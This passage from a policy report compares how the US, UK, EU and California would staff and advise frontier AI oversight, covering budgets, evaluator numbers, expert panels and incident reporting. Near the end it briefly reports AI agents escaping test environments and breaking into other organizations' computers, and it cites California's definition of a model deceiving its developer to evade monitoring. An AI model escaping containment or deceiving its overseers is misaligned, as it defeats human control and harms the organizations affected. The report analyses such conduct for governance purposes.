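The administration has asked Congress to raise the center's budget from $11 million to $28 million in fiscal year 2027, while cutting NIST's laboratory programs as a whole from $843.9 million to $729.2 million, according to NIST's *Budget Updates and Discussion* (2026). Congress does not have to approve the request. In November, a month into that fiscal year, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News, still gave the center's allocation as $10 million a year.

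The same report puts this at about one-eighth of the UK institute's budget, while Transformer gives the UK institute almost six times the American center's funding and more than three times its staff. The two funding ratios are compatible, since eight times $10 million is $80 million and six times $15 million is $90 million. The institute's website has listed funding of £66 million a year, which is consistent with both estimates, and more than 100 technical staff. If the American center has less than a third of the UK institute's staff, it probably employs a few dozen people.

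When the European Commission set up its AI Office in 2024, it planned for about 140 staff, including lawyers, economists, administrators and people who promote AI research and adoption. Only some of them supervise general-purpose models. The Commission pays for the Office from the EU budget. Under the Digital Services Act, it charges the largest online platforms a yearly supervisory fee of up to 0.05% of their worldwide net income, but the AI Act, as passed in 2024, has no comparable fee for frontier developers.

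New York's office does not open until January 2027, so its staffing is still only planned. It should benefit from being part of the Department of Financial Services, which recovers most of its costs by billing the banks and insurers it supervises. In 2022 the legislature let the department bill licensed cryptocurrency companies too. Before then, it had supervised that new and technical industry for years without being able to charge it.

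### What three federal bills would provide

In 2026, Congress had before it three texts that would create or strengthen a federal body for frontier AI. The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Obernolte and Trahan, 2026) would provide the most funding. The House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026) would provide a fifth as much per year. The FRONTIER Act, which would give its officials the most power, would provide no general funding.

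| | Great American AI Act draft (June) | H.R. 9363, committee text (June) | FRONTIER Act (July) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Body | Testing center with licensing duties | Testing center | Under Secretary who regulates developers |
| Money authorized | $100 million a year, 2027–2029 | $20 million a year, 2027–2032 | None |
| Pay above the ordinary scale | Up to the Vice President's salary | Up to the Vice President's salary | No provision |
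| Limit on specially paid experts | None | 15 | No provision |
| Fees | From large developers and licensed verification organizations, up to the center's full costs | None | From large developers, for the cost of registration only |
| Expiry | Three years after enactment | Five years after enactment | None |

An authorization permits spending, but Congress must pass a separate appropriation to provide the money, and that can be smaller or zero. So the most valuable part of the Obernolte and Trahan draft may be its fee clause rather than its $100 million authorization. The center could charge large developers and verification organizations for all its work under the main oversight sections, and spend the proceeds without waiting for an appropriation. If five developers split a $100 million bill equally, each would pay $20 million, or 0.1% of revenue for a company with $20 billion in sales.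 The fee would also give companies less leverage over the center than it might seem to, because they would have to pay even if they disliked its findings.

The draft's weakness is that it expires after three years. The Commerce Department could keep running a testing center afterward by executive decision, as it does now, but the special salaries and the fees would lose their legal basis. A recruit who started a year after enactment could count on only two years at the advertised pay. An expiry date also makes all staff less likely to keep their jobs, which in Gailmard and Patty's model discourages officials from learning the work.

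H.R. 9363 lasts longer, but its funding is small. Its $20 million is twice the center's recent appropriation but less than the $28 million in the administration's own request. Obernolte told the July hearing that the center would need closer to $100 million a year. FedScoop reports that he offered an amendment for that amount in committee but withdrew it because nobody could yet say exactly what the center would need. Transformer, citing two people familiar with the discussions, reports instead that a procedural rule barred the committee from exceeding $20 million, which stopped such amendments before anyone formally introduced them. On either account, the $20 million figure has little to do with an estimate of what the center's work would cost.

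The center would reach the limit of 15 before it ran out of money. Fifteen people at the maximum salary would cost $4.3 million a year before benefits, about 22% of the budget. The center could hire any number of others on ordinary pay, since the limit appears in the paragraph on specially paid experts. But the House Science Committee text is carelessly drafted. It allows no more than 15 appointments "under this subsection", and the same subsection contains the general power to appoint staff, so a literal reading would cap the entire center at 15 people. The phrase probably comes from an existing 15-person limit in NIST's statute, which the June draft would have repealed. Replacing "subsection" with "paragraph" would fix the problem.

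The FRONTIER Act would create far more work than H.R. 9363. Besides the rules on safety frameworks and verification organizations, the Under Secretary would have 180 days to write criteria for deciding which changes to a model are substantial and to build a confidential channel for incident reports. The office would then review every report developers submitted and settle disputes about redactions within 30 days. Each large developer would also send it a summary of the risks from internal use of its models, normally every three months.

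The FRONTIER Act authorizes no money for the office and contains no special hiring power. Its only fee covers the cost of administering registration, which mostly means keeping a list of companies, owners and contacts. The fee would also come too late to help pay for writing the rules, which are due six months after enactment, because registration begins after a year. Congress could still fund the office in a later spending bill, but until it did, the Under Secretary would have to find money and staff within the Commerce Department.

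The FRONTIER Act's office would need its own technical staff. The sponsors may have expected H.R. 9363 to supply the experts, since they have been trying to pass parts of the June draft separately. But that bill forbids any government to regulate a company's related activities using information the company gave the testing center. The center's evaluators might know what was wrong with a model and be unable to pass the company's information to the regulator for that purpose.

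### How many evaluators the work would take

Suppose a government wanted to test every frontier model before release. OpenAI proposed something close to this in June 2026. Under its plan, the testing center would have to evaluate models beforehand but could not block them, and a developer could go ahead if the center missed a deadline. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, points out that such a requirement has force only in proportion to the center's capacity. An understaffed center would simply run out of time. (A deadline may also make reviewers more prone to error, which studies of other regulators have examined.)

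Little's law, a result from the mathematics of queues, gives a rough idea of the staff needed. In a system where work does not pile up indefinitely, the average number of jobs in progress is

L = λ × W

where λ is the average rate at which jobs arrive and W is the average time each one takes. Assume that four developers each release a model every 42 days, and that a review takes 30 days. Then λ is 4/42, or about 0.095 models a day, and L is 0.095 × 30, or about 2.9 reviews at once. With ten evaluators on each review, the center needs about 29 people.

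All these inputs are illustrative assumptions. The next table varies them one at a time, except in the last row, and keeps ten evaluators per review.

| Case | Developers | Days between one developer's releases | Days per review | Reviews at once | Evaluators |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 4 | 42 | 30 | 2.9 | 29 |
| Quick review | 4 | 42 | 10 | 1.0 | 10 |
| Slow releases | 4 | 90 | 30 | 1.3 | 13 |
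| One more developer | 5 | 42 | 30 | 3.6 | 36 |
| Long review | 4 | 42 | 60 | 5.7 | 57 |
| Five developers, fast releases, long review | 5 | 21 | 60 | 14.3 | 143 |

Khan counts roughly five frontier laboratories, so the row with one more developer may be more accurate than the starting case. The length of a review matters as much as the number of companies, and it is the only input the government largely controls. A center can always keep up by testing less thoroughly, which would be hard for outsiders to notice.

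Averages also understate the need, because companies do not space their releases evenly. If releases in the starting case came at random, more than three reviews would be under way about 32% of the time. To have enough teams 93% of the time, a center would need five, or 50 people. Evaluators also take leave, train, write up methods and respond to incidents. If they spent 70% of their time on reviews, the starting figure of 29 people would rise to 41. AI tools may reduce the number of people each review takes, but the center would then need staff who could judge the quality of the automated tests.

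The starting case could still be staffed under H.R. 9363. With about three reviews running at once, 15 specially paid experts would fill five places on each team, and staff on ordinary pay could fill the other five. If each of the 29 people cost $300,000 a year with benefits and overheads, which is another assumption, the total would be $8.7 million. That would be less than half of $20 million, but it would use almost all of CAISSI's present $10 million, leaving little for computing power or any work besides reviewing new models.

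The FRONTIER Act leaves most testing to companies and private assessors, so the office would need fewer people for routine reading. Five very large developers would generate at least 35 documents a year: 20 quarterly risk summaries, ten assessments from verification organizations and five compliance audits. If two officials spent two weeks on each, about 1.3 documents would be in progress at a time, by Little's law, and the office would need fewer than three full-time readers. It could keep up with this scheduled reading on a very small budget. But it could check little of what it read by testing models, and it would need that capacity if the Secretary had to decide whether a model was dangerous enough to suspend.

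### Staffing in other high-risk industries

Regulators that already do this kind of work offer another way to estimate the number. In *Public vs Private Bodies*, Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024) compared nine auditing regimes, eight of them mainly American. They chose critical sectors with rapid innovation, then picked a typical product or security system in each. The cases were aircraft certification, radio devices, medical software, company accounts, financial securities, large online platforms in the EU, and cybersecurity at nuclear plants, power grids and government contractors.

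For each case, the researchers scored the features of the industry that might call for a public auditor. For example, they used the length and maturity of technical standards to measure uncertainty about risk, and a standard index to measure market concentration. They then ranked the industries by these scores and compared the ranking with how much of the auditing a public body did. Public bodies did more of the auditing where the risks were severe and uncertain, where checking a company's claims was costly and involved sensitive information, and where there were few companies to check. Nuclear cybersecurity and aviation ranked high. Private auditors did most of the work on radio devices and company accounts, where there are too many products or firms for an agency to examine each one.

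Stein and colleagues estimated staffing needs by scaling each public body's workforce to the size of the American generative AI industry, which they put at $25 billion in 2024. In a hypothetical case, 1,000 auditors for a $250 billion industry would become 100 for AI. They concluded that a country like the United States might need hundreds of full-time auditing staff if AI turned out to be as critical and concentrated as the industries with the most public involvement.

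This is a very rough method, as its authors acknowledge. Revenue is a poor guide to workload. If five companies double their sales, the formula would double the staff, even though the number of models to test may not change. The study also describes how governments staff these regimes but doesn't measure whether the regimes work. If aviation regulators have too few inspectors, basing AI staffing on their numbers would reproduce the shortage.

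Stein and colleagues' figure for individual tests may be more useful. They assume that some model or security audits will take up to a dozen auditors for a single threat. A review covering cyberattacks, biological weapons, chemical weapons and loss of control could then need 48 people instead of ten. In the starting case above, that would mean about 137 evaluators. So "hundreds" is plausible if government staff do deep testing across several threats themselves, but a few dozen may be enough if they do it selectively.

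Governments can reduce the number of technical staff they need by choosing which work to keep. Stein and colleagues would have public bodies run the sensitive tests, such as those that examine a model's internal workings or try to get it to help with weapons. Private auditors, under government supervision, could check governance and most security arrangements, and run standard benchmarks that need only ordinary access to the model. The public body would still need a high share of technical specialists. They make up more than 70% of auditing teams at the US Food and Drug Administration, which assesses complex products directly. An AI agency that hired mainly lawyers and policy staff might be unable to run tests, however many people it employed.

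### Borrowed staff and moves to and from industry

A government that cannot match private pay for a whole career can try to bring in experts for a few years. Kratsios told the July hearing that the center should recruit talented people for "tours of duty". The yearly report that H.R. 9363 requires could recommend fellowships and temporary assignments from other agencies or from outside government. The bill would also let the center exchange staff with similar institutes abroad, except in countries that US law lists as adversaries. Under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, American agencies can already borrow people from universities and many nonprofits for up to two years at a time, usually renewable for another two. The home institution can keep paying them, so the federal pay scale need not limit their salaries. The Act does not cover employees of for-profit companies, so an agency cannot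 use it to borrow an engineer from a frontier developer.

Temporary staff are especially useful when several models arrive at once. Stein and colleagues suggest keeping a pool of accredited experts from universities and companies, with contracts agreed in advance so that the agency can call on them quickly. But outsiders cannot replace permanent officials. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from the Office of Rep. Trahan, the June draft would require any contractor, consultant or fellow from outside the government to certify, before starting AI work for an agency, that they would not perform "inherently governmental functions". The agency's head would also have to sign. A fellow could presumably run a test and explain the result, but a federal employee would have to understand the explanation and decide what to do about it.

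People who join from industry bring conflicts of interest. Federal criminal law bars employees from working on a matter that would directly and predictably affect their own finances, unless they get a waiver or an exemption applies. Someone with shares in a frontier developer would have to sell them or avoid working on that company's models. Selling is easy if the company is publicly traded but can be very hard if it is private. There are only about five developers to oversee, so an evaluator who must avoid one is unavailable for about a fifth of the work, possibly the part they know best.

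The rules on leaving are looser. Former federal employees may never represent a company before the government on a specific matter, such as a license, that they worked on personally and substantially. They can still work for the company and advise colleagues behind the scenes. Senior employees also face a one-year ban on lobbying their old agency. In 2025 that ban applied to people with basic pay above about $195,000, which staff on the ordinary scale do not reach. The special salaries in the June draft and H.R. 9363 would therefore subject some technical experts to this ban. Britain and the EU also screen jobs taken in the first two years after leaving. Senior British civil servants generally need permission, and EU officials must notify their institution.

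Neither H.R. 9363 nor the FRONTIER Act adds its own limits for government staff, although the FRONTIER Act requires verification organizations to prove that they are independent of the AI industry. A long ban on joining any frontier developer would make it harder for companies to influence officials with the prospect of a job. It would also keep an AI evaluator from working for most of the field's leading employers, and many good candidates would refuse the post. Barring former staff only from working on models they had reviewed would deter fewer candidates and still address the most direct conflict of interest.

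## Expert panels and sub-committees

An expert panel is a standing or temporary group of outside specialists who advise a regulator. The regulator makes the decisions and is free to ignore the advice. Members usually keep their university or research jobs, so a government that cannot hire enough specialists can still get advice from people who would never accept a civil-service salary. A panel's influence depends on details that legislators often leave for later.

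### Four choices that decide a panel's influence

Legislators must first decide who appoints the members, because an official who expects unwelcome advice can pick agreeable advisers or dismiss the others. In June 2025, the US health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., dismissed all 17 members of the federal committee that recommends vaccines. Legislators must also decide who can start a review. If only the regulator can, the panel will never examine a problem that the regulator wants to avoid.

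Access to information matters especially for frontier AI because companies hold most of the evidence. A panel that sees only published material knows little more than any well-read outsider. The last choice is whether the regulator must respond to the panel's advice, since officials with no such duty can set aside a warning without explaining why.

The table shows these choices for two EU bodies, the panels in the FRONTIER Act, and two much older American examples: the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, which advises the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and the advisory committees of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA).

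| Panel | Who appoints it | Who can start a review | What it may see | Must the regulator answer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU scientific panel | European Commission | The panel or the AI Office; national authorities through the Office | Company documents, if the AI Office agrees | It must process an alert within two weeks, but need not explain why it closes one |
| EU advisory forum | European Commission | Commission or AI Board | No special access | No |
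| FRONTIER Act panels | Left to regulation | Left to regulation | Left to regulation | No duty in the bill |
| Reactor safeguards committee | Nuclear Regulatory Commission | Automatic for major reactor licenses; also the Commission or the committee | The full application, including confidential parts | No statutory duty, but staff normally reply |
| FDA advisory committees | FDA or health secretary | FDA, which must explain why it did not refer a new type of drug | The company's evidence and FDA staff's analysis | Yes, for drugs, within 90 days |

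### The EU's scientific panel

The EU has gone furthest in giving outside scientists a formal role in overseeing frontier models. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 68*, the AI Act's scientific panel alerts the AI Office to systemic risks, helps develop ways to evaluate models, and advises on which models carry systemic risk. National authorities can also ask for the panel's help. Its members must not take instructions from anyone.

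The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets the detailed rules for the panel. The Commission chooses up to 60 members after an open call for applications, and they serve renewable two-year terms. It must appoint one to three nationals of each EU country, and the same for Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway, as long as qualified people apply and the panel still covers the necessary fields. At least four-fifths of the members must come from these countries.

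In *Europe’s Advanced AI Strategy Depends on a Scientific Panel* (2025), Kai Zenner, an adviser to a member of the European Parliament, objected to the quotas before the Commission made its choice. He doubted that countries as small as Malta or Cyprus would each have an expert ready for the job. He wanted the Commission to use the exceptions in the rules and choose people with direct experience of testing frontier models outside the companies. He thought earlier European expert groups had too many generalists who were far from the technology.

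The conflict rules are stricter about current ties to industry than about past ones. During the term, a member may not work for an AI provider or have a contract with one that could affect the member's independence. Members must also declare any other interest, including one held through close relatives, that might appear to compromise them, and the panel's secretariat publishes the declarations. There is no waiting period, so someone could join the panel a month after leaving a frontier developer.

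The AI Office has considerable control over the panel's daily work. The Office and the Commission's research service provide the secretariat, which must agree to the panel's rules of procedure. The Commission picks the chair after a recommendation from the members, and it pays members only for tasks that the AI Office has requested. An expert who spends weeks preparing a warning that the Office did not request gets expenses at most, which is an odd incentive when the system relies on the panel to notice what officials have missed.

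### What happens to a qualified alert

The panel's most distinctive power is to issue a "qualified alert", a formal warning about a particular model. Under the European Commission's *Article 90*, the panel can do so if it has reason to suspect that the model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the conditions for a model with systemic risk. The second ground could cover an unusually capable model trained with less than 10^25 operations.

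An alert goes through these steps:

1. Members prepare the alert on their own initiative. It must give the facts, the reasons and a point of contact at the developer.
2. The panel votes. An alert needs a majority of all members, which means 31 votes on a panel of 60.
3. The panel sends the alert to the AI Office through a secure channel. The Office has two weeks to process it, but it can ask for more information, and the two weeks then run only from the point when the alert is complete.
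4. The Office decides whether to request documents from the developer, evaluate the model or request measures such as restricting it. It must inform the AI Board, which represents the member states, before it acts.
5. If the Office decides to do none of these, it closes the alert.

The last step is the weak point, because when the panel warns that a model is dangerous, the Office can close the alert without giving the panel any reasons. The same regulation requires the Office to explain to the panel why it refuses a request for company documents, and to give reasons when it turns down a national authority that wants the panel's help. The Office must also report regularly to the AI Board on the document requests, but not on the alerts it has closed.

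The Act is ambiguous about what should follow an alert. According to the preamble, alerts "trigger follow-ups, such as investigations" (Mishcon de Reya, *Recital 163*), but Article 90 provides only that the Commission "may" use its powers. A preamble can help a court interpret an EU law but creates no obligation of its own, so the weaker wording of Article 90 probably prevails.

An alert needs a majority of all 60 members, so not voting has the same effect as voting no. If 12 members did not vote, an alert would need 31 of the remaining 48 votes, or 65%. The panel could make the majority easier to reach with a "silence procedure", which treats members who do not object as agreeing. The regulation lets the rules of procedure include one, but it is not clear that an alert approved this way would meet the majority requirement.

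The member in charge of a task, called the rapporteur, needs the support of 20 members, a third of the panel, to seek access to a company's confidential documents. The rapporteur must then show the AI Office that the task is impossible without them. If the Office agrees, the Commission requests the documents, and only the rapporteur and up to two colleagues may read them. At least 28 of the 31 members who voted for an alert would therefore have to trust their colleagues about confidential evidence they had not seen. Restricting access protects trade secrets and makes leaks less likely, but it gives up to three people great influence over what the rest of the panel believes.

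Panel members can get much more access to a model if the European Commission appoints them to evaluate it. *Article 92* allows such evaluations, particularly after an alert, and *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets the Commission appoint panel members without another call for applications. Their access can include the model's weights, the numerical parameters that determine its behavior, and can match that of the developer's own employees. The Commission can also make the developer switch off logging so that the company cannot see what the evaluators try.

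The conflict-of-interest check for evaluators goes further back than the one for panel members. The Commission must consider an expert's contracts with AI providers over at least the previous 12 months, but it does not have to reject anyone who had one. The developer may object that an evaluator is not independent or qualified, but it cannot veto the appointment. If the case leads to a fine, the developer has a right to see the Commission's file but not the panel's internal documents, which should make panel members more willing to write frankly.

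### Who sits on the panel and what it has done

The panel took a long time to set up. Applications closed in September 2025, and the Commission announced the 60 members on June 1, 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026). By then developers' duties had applied for ten months, though the Commission's enforcement powers would not take effect for another two months.

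The European Commission lists members from all 27 EU countries, plus Iceland and Norway, who fill 49 of the 60 seats. The other 11 seats, one fewer than the maximum allowed, went to people from countries such as Canada, the United States and China. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an Irish researcher on catastrophic risk, is chair, and Nicolas Moës of Belgium is vice-chair. Most members work in universities.

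Despite the quotas, the panel includes the kind of specialists Zenner wanted. Yoshua Bengio is a member, as are Marius Hobbhahn, who co-founded Apollo Research, and Adam Gleave, who co-founded FAR.AI. Both organizations test frontier models. Two other members, Miles Brundage and Jacob Hilton, used to work at OpenAI. The membership list does not show which stronger candidates the Commission turned away to make room for every country.

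Complete independence is hard in this field because outside testers depend on developers for access to unreleased models, even when no money changes hands. A tester who votes for an alert may find the next developer less willing to give access. One member's tie to the regulator raises a different problem. Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules* reported in August that Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, had become Lead Scientific Adviser, and he was still on the Commission's list of panel members in November. The conflict-of-interest rules cover ties to AI companies, but they do not stop somebody from advising the AI Office and also voting on alerts that might embarrass it.

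After the incidents in which AI agents escaped their test environments, the panel held a special meeting on October 9 about loss of control, whether humans can still monitor models, and AI systems that improve themselves. According to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, members then contributed questions to the AI Office's information requests to OpenAI and Anthropic. The Office asked for every case in which a model had breached containment, whether the EU was affected, and what the companies had changed since.

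That account, published on November 25, mentions no qualified alert, and there is no public sign of one as of early December 2026. The panel may still have sent one, because the regulation does not clearly include alerts among the opinions and recommendations that are normally public, and the secretariat can withhold confidential material. More likely, the panel has not needed to send one, because the AI Office was already looking into the incidents and wanted the panel's help. Alerts will matter more when the panel is worried about a model and the Office is not. The panel was still deciding what its initial work on cyberattacks, manipulation, weapons and loss of control should cover when it first met in person on November 23.

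### The AI Board and the advisory forum

Under the European Commission's *Article 65*, the AI Board consists of one representative from each member state, serving a three-year term that the state can renew once. The AI Office attends its meetings but cannot vote. The Office must consult the Board before evaluating a frontier model, but the Board cannot block the evaluation.

The Act gives the Board two standing sub-groups. One is for market surveillance authorities, the national bodies that enforce product rules. The other is for notifying authorities, which approve the organizations that certify high-risk AI systems. The European Commission's *Member States’ nominations for ‘Phase III’ AI Board sub-groups* (2025) asked each government to nominate one technical-level official and a substitute for each sub-group. The two sub-groups deal mainly with AI in regulated uses and products and do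 not specialize in frontier models.

The Board can create other sub-groups. European Commission minutes mention a "GPAI Steering Group" (GPAI stands for general-purpose AI), which in April 2025 was due to discuss the third draft of the code of practice for general-purpose models. Some Board members complained at the time that governments needed longer to comment. Another sub-group has written reports on technical standards, and a third has worked with medical-device regulators on how their rules fit with the AI Act.

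Such groups let a few officials follow a technical subject closely between meetings of the full Board. This may be necessary because the Board meets infrequently. The European Commission lists ten Board meetings between September 2024 and November 2026, about one every 89 days, while the AI Office has two weeks to process an alert. To evaluate a model quickly, the Office would have to consult the Board in writing or call an extra meeting.

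Companies and campaigners give their views through the advisory forum. It has 174 members, whom the Commission chose from more than 700 applicants. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Advisory Forum* (2026) explains that the membership must balance commercial with non-commercial interests, and small companies with larger ones. Five European bodies have permanent seats, including the EU's agencies for fundamental rights and cybersecurity. The forum must meet at least twice a year and publish an annual report.

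The AI Act Advisory Forum writes opinions when the Commission or the Board asks for them, but it cannot issue alerts. The Commission must consult it when preparing requests for technical standards. At the forum's second meeting, on November 16, members elected Laura Lázaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy and Technology Europe and Catarina Nunes Santos of the Portuguese company Starkdata as co-chairs, according to the European Commission's *The AI Act Advisory Forum holds its second meeting*. Members also discussed AI companions and AI agents in small groups.

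Keeping the forum separate from the scientific panel is sensible. Companies can use the forum to share useful knowledge about what a rule would cost or whether it is workable, but they do not get a vote on whether their own or a competitor's model is dangerous. California's SB 1047, by contrast, would have put the industry's representative and the safety experts on the same board.

### What the FRONTIER Act's panels would leave out

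The FRONTIER Act covers expert panels in a single clause. The July bill text published by the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan requires the Under Secretary to write procedures for forming panels on "one or more specific catastrophic risks". The panels would advise on issuing and revoking the licenses of independent verification organizations, the private bodies that would assess the largest developers.

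Organizing panels by risk makes sense because a microbiologist could judge the quality of an applicant's tests of whether its AI helps with biological weapons, and a security specialist could do the same for cyberattacks. The panels could also be useful after licensing. The Under Secretary must revoke a license if new technology makes the holder's methods obsolete, and officials without a technical background would struggle to recognize when that happens.

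But this is the only job the bill gives the panels. The Under Secretary could set the minimum requirements for safety frameworks, raise the computing threshold and interpret reports of serious incidents without consulting a panel. The Secretary of Commerce could also suspend a model without consulting one. With about five very large developers, there might be only a few licensed verifiers, so a panel could advise on a small number of applications in the first year and then have almost nothing to do.

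The bill also leaves all four design choices to the Under Secretary or to general law. The Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 would probably settle some of them. It requires most federal panels of outsiders to have a charter, a fairly balanced membership and public meetings, with exceptions for trade secrets and classified material. It does not generally require an agency to respond to the advice it receives. Since the bill requires no technical qualifications of the Under Secretary, a panel, which would advise on auditors rather than models, might be the only part of the system where the government is sure to hear from scientists.

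### Compulsory review of nuclear reactors

Congress wrote the reactor safeguards committee into law because the Atomic Energy Commission had ignored its advice. In June 1956 the committee told the Commission that there was too little information to be sure that Fermi 1, a proposed reactor near Detroit, would be safe. The Commission kept the report confidential and issued a construction permit two months later. Members of Congress were furious when they found out. In 1957 they made the committee a legal requirement, required it to review every application for a power reactor and made its reports public.

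Fermi 1 suffered a partial meltdown in 1966, after a loose metal plate blocked the flow of coolant. The accident released little radiation, and it doesn't show that the committee had predicted this failure. But the episode explains why the law requires the agency to get the committee's review for any important license and to publish the result, except for classified or otherwise protected material.

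The committee has at most 15 members, whom the Nuclear Regulatory Commission appoints for four-year terms. It has its own staff and can also examine safety questions on its own initiative. The Commission does not have to follow the committee's advice, and the statute does not require a response. In practice the agency's staff reply in writing, and both the advice and the reply are normally public.

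Outside reviewers can add to a safety review even when the agency's staff are experts. In March 2017, for example, the agency began its detailed review of a small reactor proposed by NuScale, an American company. In 2020, the committee drew attention to a problem with boron, which operators dissolve in a reactor's water to absorb neutrons. In some accidents, water with too little boron could collect in the reactor and might restart the nuclear reaction. NuScale changed the design. The committee sent its final letter in July 2020, and the staff completed their safety evaluation a month later.

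The statute also gives the committee some protection from the White House. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the agency to cut the committee's staff and functions to the minimum the law requires and to focus its reviews on novel issues, but only Congress can abolish the committee. The scientific panel in Brussels has similar protection, because the AI Act requires the Commission to have one. A panel under the FRONTIER Act would be less protected, because its size and working methods would depend on regulations that a later Under Secretary could rewrite.

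### Votes at the FDA

The FDA's advisory committees usually meet in public, hear from the company and from FDA staff, and vote on specific questions, such as whether a drug's benefits outweigh its risks. Since 2007 the agency has had to refer any drug with a new active ingredient to a committee before approving it, or explain why it did not. Officials must act on a committee's recommendation about a drug within 90 days or explain the delay, and they must record the reasons for their final decision.

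Because FDA advisory committees vote, researchers can measure how often the agency disagrees with them. *Association Between Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committee Recommendations and Agency Actions* (Zhang, Schwartz and Ross, 2019) examined 376 meetings with votes between 2008 and 2015. The FDA disagreed with the committee 22% of the time, and in three-quarters of those cases it was more restrictive. Disagreement was more common when the committee was divided.

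*Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making on Prescription Drugs* (Daval, Teng and colleagues, 2023) covered only human drugs. From 2010 to 2021, the FDA's decisions matched 262 of 298 votes, or 88%. It approved new drugs after 97% of favorable votes, but it also approved about a third of those that committees had voted against. So when they disagreed in this study, the FDA was more often the more lenient of the two. The results probably differ mainly because the first study also covered medical devices and safety actions. The second also followed drugs for longer, so a drug that the FDA first rejected and later approved, perhaps with better evidence, could count as an approval.

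Neither figure measures the committees' influence. An agency that agrees with its advisers 88% of the time may be following them, or it may have reached the same conclusions from the same evidence. The FDA also chooses most of the cases its committees review, and it tends to refer the difficult ones. If it referred easy cases too, agreement would be higher without the committees having any more influence.

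The most famous disagreement concerned Aduhelm, a drug for Alzheimer's disease. In November 2020, ten of the committee's 11 voting members voted that the company's one successful trial was not good enough as primary evidence that the drug worked, and the other was uncertain. The FDA approved the drug anyway in June 2021, on the ground that it cleared a protein from the brain, and three committee members resigned. The vote had made the weakness of the evidence public before the approval, which gave doctors, insurers and congressional investigators a reason to look harder at it.

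Drug committee meetings also became less frequent despite the duty to explain, falling from 50 in 2012 to 18 in 2021, according to Daval and colleagues. An agency under pressure will write a short explanation if that is easier than organizing a public meeting.

### Delay, conflicts of interest and political cover

The obvious objection to compulsory panels is that they cause delays. Nuclear reviews take years, and frontier developers may release a new model every few weeks. If four developers each released one every 42 days, as in the earlier staffing example, a panel would have to review about 35 models a year. The reactor safeguards committee holds around ten full meetings a year, so a panel that met as often would have to review three or four models at each meeting.

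How much a panel delays decisions depends on how it works, though. The committee reviewed NuScale's design alongside the agency's staff, so its final letter did not add years to the process. The EU panel could divide into 20 teams of three, each handling fewer than two of those 35 models a year. That is a plausible load for people with other jobs, if the reviews are short. A law could also require panel review only for models clearly more capable than earlier ones, and let the regulator act first in an emergency and consult the panel afterward.

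Conflicts of interest are harder to deal with, because so many people who understand frontier models have worked for a developer, have taken money from one or hope to join one. Experience at the FDA suggests that some ties matter more than others. *Financial Conflict of Interest Disclosure and Voting Patterns* (Lurie et al., 2006) covers 221 drug committee meetings from 2001 to 2004. At least one participant disclosed a conflict at 73% of the meetings. Excluding the conflicted members would have made many votes less favorable to the drug but would not have changed the majority in any of them.

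*Revisiting Financial Conflicts of Interest in FDA Advisory Committees* (Pham-Kanter, 2014) compared members' votes by the kind of financial tie they had. Members with no financial ties voted for a company's product about 52% of the time. The rate was 63% for members with a tie only to that company, and 84% for those who sat on its advisory board but not on a competitor's. Members with ties to both the company and its competitors showed no clear bias. These correlations don't show that the ties changed votes, since a company may choose advisers who already like its products.

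This suggests that an AI panel should exclude members from decisions about a company if it is the only one they have ties to, and worry less about members who have worked with several. But a drug committee votes on one company's product, so ties to competitors may cancel out. An AI panel may have to judge whether a whole class of models is too dangerous, and all developers have much the same interest in that decision. The EU's ban on current ties is therefore reasonable for panel members, even though the panel loses some expertise. Its lack of a waiting period is harder to defend, since the Commission already considers ties from the previous 12 months when it appoints evaluators.

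Agencies are also suspected of using panels as political cover. An official can convene a panel when a decision is likely to be unpopular, choose the question, and say afterward that the experts agreed. The official can also avoid consulting the experts when they might disagree. Both are possible when only the regulator can consult the panel, and the FRONTIER Act's panels would carry this risk unless the Under Secretary's regulations prevented it.

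Nuclear law requires the regulator to consult its experts, and the FDA's public votes make it difficult to misrepresent what the experts thought. The EU panel can raise a subject itself, even if the AI Office is too busy or reluctant to ask, but it has no right to a reply. The Commission could create that right by amending its own regulation to require written reasons whenever the Office closes an alert, with a public version that leaves out trade secrets. The Commission already has to give written reasons when it refuses the panel a document, so the extra work would be small.

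## Reporting incidents to emergency agencies and other recipients

Outsiders usually learn of a failure inside an AI company only if the company discloses it, so most frontier AI laws require developers to report critical safety incidents, such as the loss of control of a model. The laws differ on which events count, how soon developers must report them and which office receives the reports. These differences began to matter in practice in 2026, when AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks with little supervision, escaped from test environments at several companies and broke into other organizations' computers. Yet California officials concluded that OpenAI was not required to report the best-known case.

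### What counts as an incident in California

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) lists four kinds of critical safety incident:

1. Somebody accesses, changes or steals a frontier model's weights without authorization, and death or bodily injury results.
2. A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm.
3. A developer loses control of a frontier model, and death or bodily injury results.
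4. A frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. Deception during an evaluation designed to elicit it does not count.

The first three require harm. The second probably requires harm on the scale of a catastrophic risk, which means more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. If a foreign government stole a model's weights, the developer would not have to tell California until somebody got hurt, even though the thief could have removed every safeguard by then.

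The bill's definition of an incident was broader until early September 2025, when amendments made to answer its opponents limited some types of incident to those that actually result in harm (Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2025). The Act does not explain why its whistleblower chapter uses a slightly wider definition, which also covers a theft of model weights that results only in property damage.

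### Three offices with separate jobs

SB 53 divides the work among three parts of the state government. The Office of Emergency Services (OES) receives incident reports from all frontier developers. Large developers must also send it summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, normally every three months. The Department of Technology reviews some of the law's definitions each year and recommends changes to the legislature. The Attorney General enforces the law in court and receives reports from whistleblowers. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection notes that under the July 2025 version, the Attorney General would have received the incident reports too.

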